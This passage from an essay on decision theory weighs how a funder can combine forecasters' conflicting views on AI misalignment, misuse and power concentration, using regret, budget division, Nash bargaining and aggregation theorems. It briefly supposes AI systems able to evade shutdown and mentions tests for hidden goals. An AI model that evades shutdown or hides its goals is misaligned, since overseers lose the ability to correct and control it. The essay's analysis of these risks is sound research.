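Adding an option that the funder doesn't choose can also change the decision. Suppose forecaster 3 puts a fourth risk at 58% and the other forecasters put it at zero. The largest absolute regret becomes 56 points for misalignment, 55 for misuse, 52 for concentration and 60 for the new risk. The funder should now work on concentration instead of misalignment, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Defenders can reply that forecaster 3's opinion of the fourth risk is relevant because it changes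 how much the funder could miss, but it is hard to see why that opinion should favour concentration over misalignment.

Regret is most useful when the funder can't reverse a decision and will have to justify it to people with different worldviews. The funder should first exclude any worldview it doesn't take seriously, which amounts to giving that worldview a weight of zero.

### Dividing the budget

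So far the funder has had to choose one risk, but most funders can divide their money. Suppose each forecaster controls a fifth of the budget and spends it on the risk they consider most likely. Forecasters 1 and 2 choose misalignment, forecaster 3 chooses concentration, and forecasters 4 and 5 choose misuse. Misalignment and misuse then each receive 40% of the budget, and concentration receives 20%.

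The table shows how much benefit each forecaster expects from different budgets, as a share of what they would expect if all the money went to their own first choice.

| Forecaster | Divided budget | All on misalignment | All on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 100% | 8% |
| 2 | 60% | 100% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 47% | 13% | 100% |
| 5 | 42% | 3% | 100% |

Everyone gets at least 42% from the divided budget. This is close to the best possible minimum of 47%, which comes from spending 41% on misalignment, 45% on misuse and 14% on concentration. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy has called its version of this approach worldview diversification, which means putting substantial resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible.

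The main objection to dividing the budget is that, under the linear pool with equal weights, spending everything on misalignment would reduce the risk 1.8 times as much. A funder who accepts those weights and cares only about expected harm should not give up the extra reduction to please the forecasters. But if the first dollars spent on a risk do more good than later ones, even that funder should divide the money. For instance, if the benefit grows with the square root of spending, the best split under the linear pool is about 86% for misalignment, 9% for concentration and 6% for misuse.

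Shares also make the number of forecasters with each worldview matter again. If forecasters 1 and 2 share one worldview and forecasters 4 and 5 share another, a funder who divided the money among worldviews instead of people would spend a third on each risk. Shares also work only for decisions that can be divided, such as how a government funds several research programmes, and not for decisions such as whether to ban a technology.

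Bargaining might improve on a fixed division. Suppose better tests for hidden goals in AI systems would reduce both misalignment and concentration risk, each by 90% as much as a project devoted to that risk alone. Forecaster 1 would expect a benefit of 0.9 × (60 + 8) = 61.2 from spending the whole budget on the tests, compared with 60 from spending it on misalignment alone. Forecasters 2 and 3 would also prefer the tests to their first choices. If all three switched, forecasters 4 and 5 would gain as well, because the tests would reduce both risks more than the projects they replaced.

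Without such a project, the outcome depends on what happens if the negotiations fail. A standard solution by the mathematician John Nash picks the division that maximizes the product of everyone's gains. If failure means that nobody spends anything, Nash's solution gives 39% to misalignment, 61% to misuse and nothing to concentration. Forecaster 3 accepts misuse as a second choice because the alternative is no spending. But if failure means that all five spend their own shares, forecaster 3 has no reason to give up spending on concentration, and the division stays at 40%, 40% and 20%. No other division would then help one forecaster without hurting another.

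Bargaining therefore requires no probabilities for the worldviews, but it does require deciding who takes part and what each party controls. It suits a coalition whose members could leave with their money. The resulting shares are terms of an agreement, not estimates of how likely the risks are.

### Agreement for conflicting reasons

The forecasters' agreement on a plan may be spurious, as Ann and Ben's was about misalignment, even though it seems natural for the funder to adopt a plan they all accept. In one of Mongin's examples, the people of a poor country all want a bridge to their fast-growing neighbour. Some expect it to bring in so many foreign goods and people that the old way of life will end, and they welcome this. Others want to keep the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin thinks their agreement gives an international organisation no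 reason either to fund the bridge or to refuse.

AI policy could easily produce this kind of spurious unanimity. Two advisers might both support government control of the leading AI companies, one because they expect it to slow AI down and the other because they expect it to speed AI up, so at least one of them would be wrong about its effect.

A deal between people with different worldviews can be a disguised bet of this kind. Suppose one forecaster agrees to fund work on misuse now, and in return another agrees to fund twice as much work on misalignment if AI systems are able to evade shutdown by 2030. Both may expect to gain, but only because they disagree about what AI systems will be able to do. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose that unanimous support should count only if a single set of beliefs could justify it for everyone. Deals based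 on different values can pass this test, but deals that are simply bets can't.

### Pooling beliefs and values together

The duel example originated in Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004). In their version, each man values winning at 1, not duelling at 0 and losing at −5. Each is at least 85% sure he will win, so both expect to gain from a duel. An observer who gave them equal chances and averaged their values would value the duel at −2.

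This conflict between the pooled opinion and the unanimous choice is general. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) assumed that a group derives its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from its members' values. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. They proved that such a group must take its beliefs from a single member.

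Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain the algebra behind a similar theorem. If the group always follows unanimous preferences, its valuation of a plan must be a weighted sum of its members' valuations. Each member's valuation adds up probability times value over the possible outcomes, so the group's sum contains a separate product for every person and outcome. For that sum to be the group's own expected value, it must reduce to one probability times one value per outcome. This is possible if everyone has the same probabilities, and the group's values are then a weighted sum of the members' values. It is also possible if everyone has the same values, and the group's probabilities are then a linear pool of the members' probabilities. It is impossible for two people who differ in both their probabilities and their values.

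The linear pool, which takes a weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities, has another defence. If the five forecasters care equally about every kind of catastrophe and differ only in their beliefs, a funder who wants to respect every choice they all agree on must use it.

Gilboa and colleagues reach a similar result for people with different values. They require the group to follow its members only when the members agree on the probability of every outcome involved. The members disagree on the probabilities in the duel, so the group may reject it. Their theorem shows that, under this condition, the group's beliefs and values must each be a linear combination of its members', but it doesn't determine the weights.

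The weaker requirement is still too strong if people have private information, as they did in Mongin's urn example. Mongin and Pivato imagine three possible states, with probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. One person learns that the third state is false, and another learns that the first is false. Each then gives the middle state a 4% chance, and both prefer a bet that pays in either of the other two. They agree on their chance of winning, so under the requirement the group should take the bet. But together they know that the middle state is true and the bet will lose. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) adds that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the requirement could have worked out what they jointly know.

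Dietrich responds by requiring the group to follow unanimous choices only when its members share all their beliefs, and by also requiring it to update rationally. These requirements lead him to the geometric pool. The theorems support different pools because they assume different views of what a group owes its members, and they don't show which view a funder should take.

The conflict matters for ranking AI risks because people disagree about severity as well as probability. Suppose two advisers both give a coup a 4% chance and a severity of 5, for an expected harm of 4 × 5, or 20. One gives a misalignment catastrophe a 16% chance and a severity of 1, and the other gives it a 1% chance and a severity of 16. Both therefore put its expected harm at 16 and would work on coups first. Averaging their probabilities and severities separately, then multiplying, gives misalignment an expected harm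 of 8.5 × 8.5, or about 72, which ranks it far above coups. A funder that manages the advisers' own money can reasonably do what they both want. A government responsible for the outcome has reason to discount their agreement, because they reach the same expected harm for misalignment from opposite views of its probability and severity.
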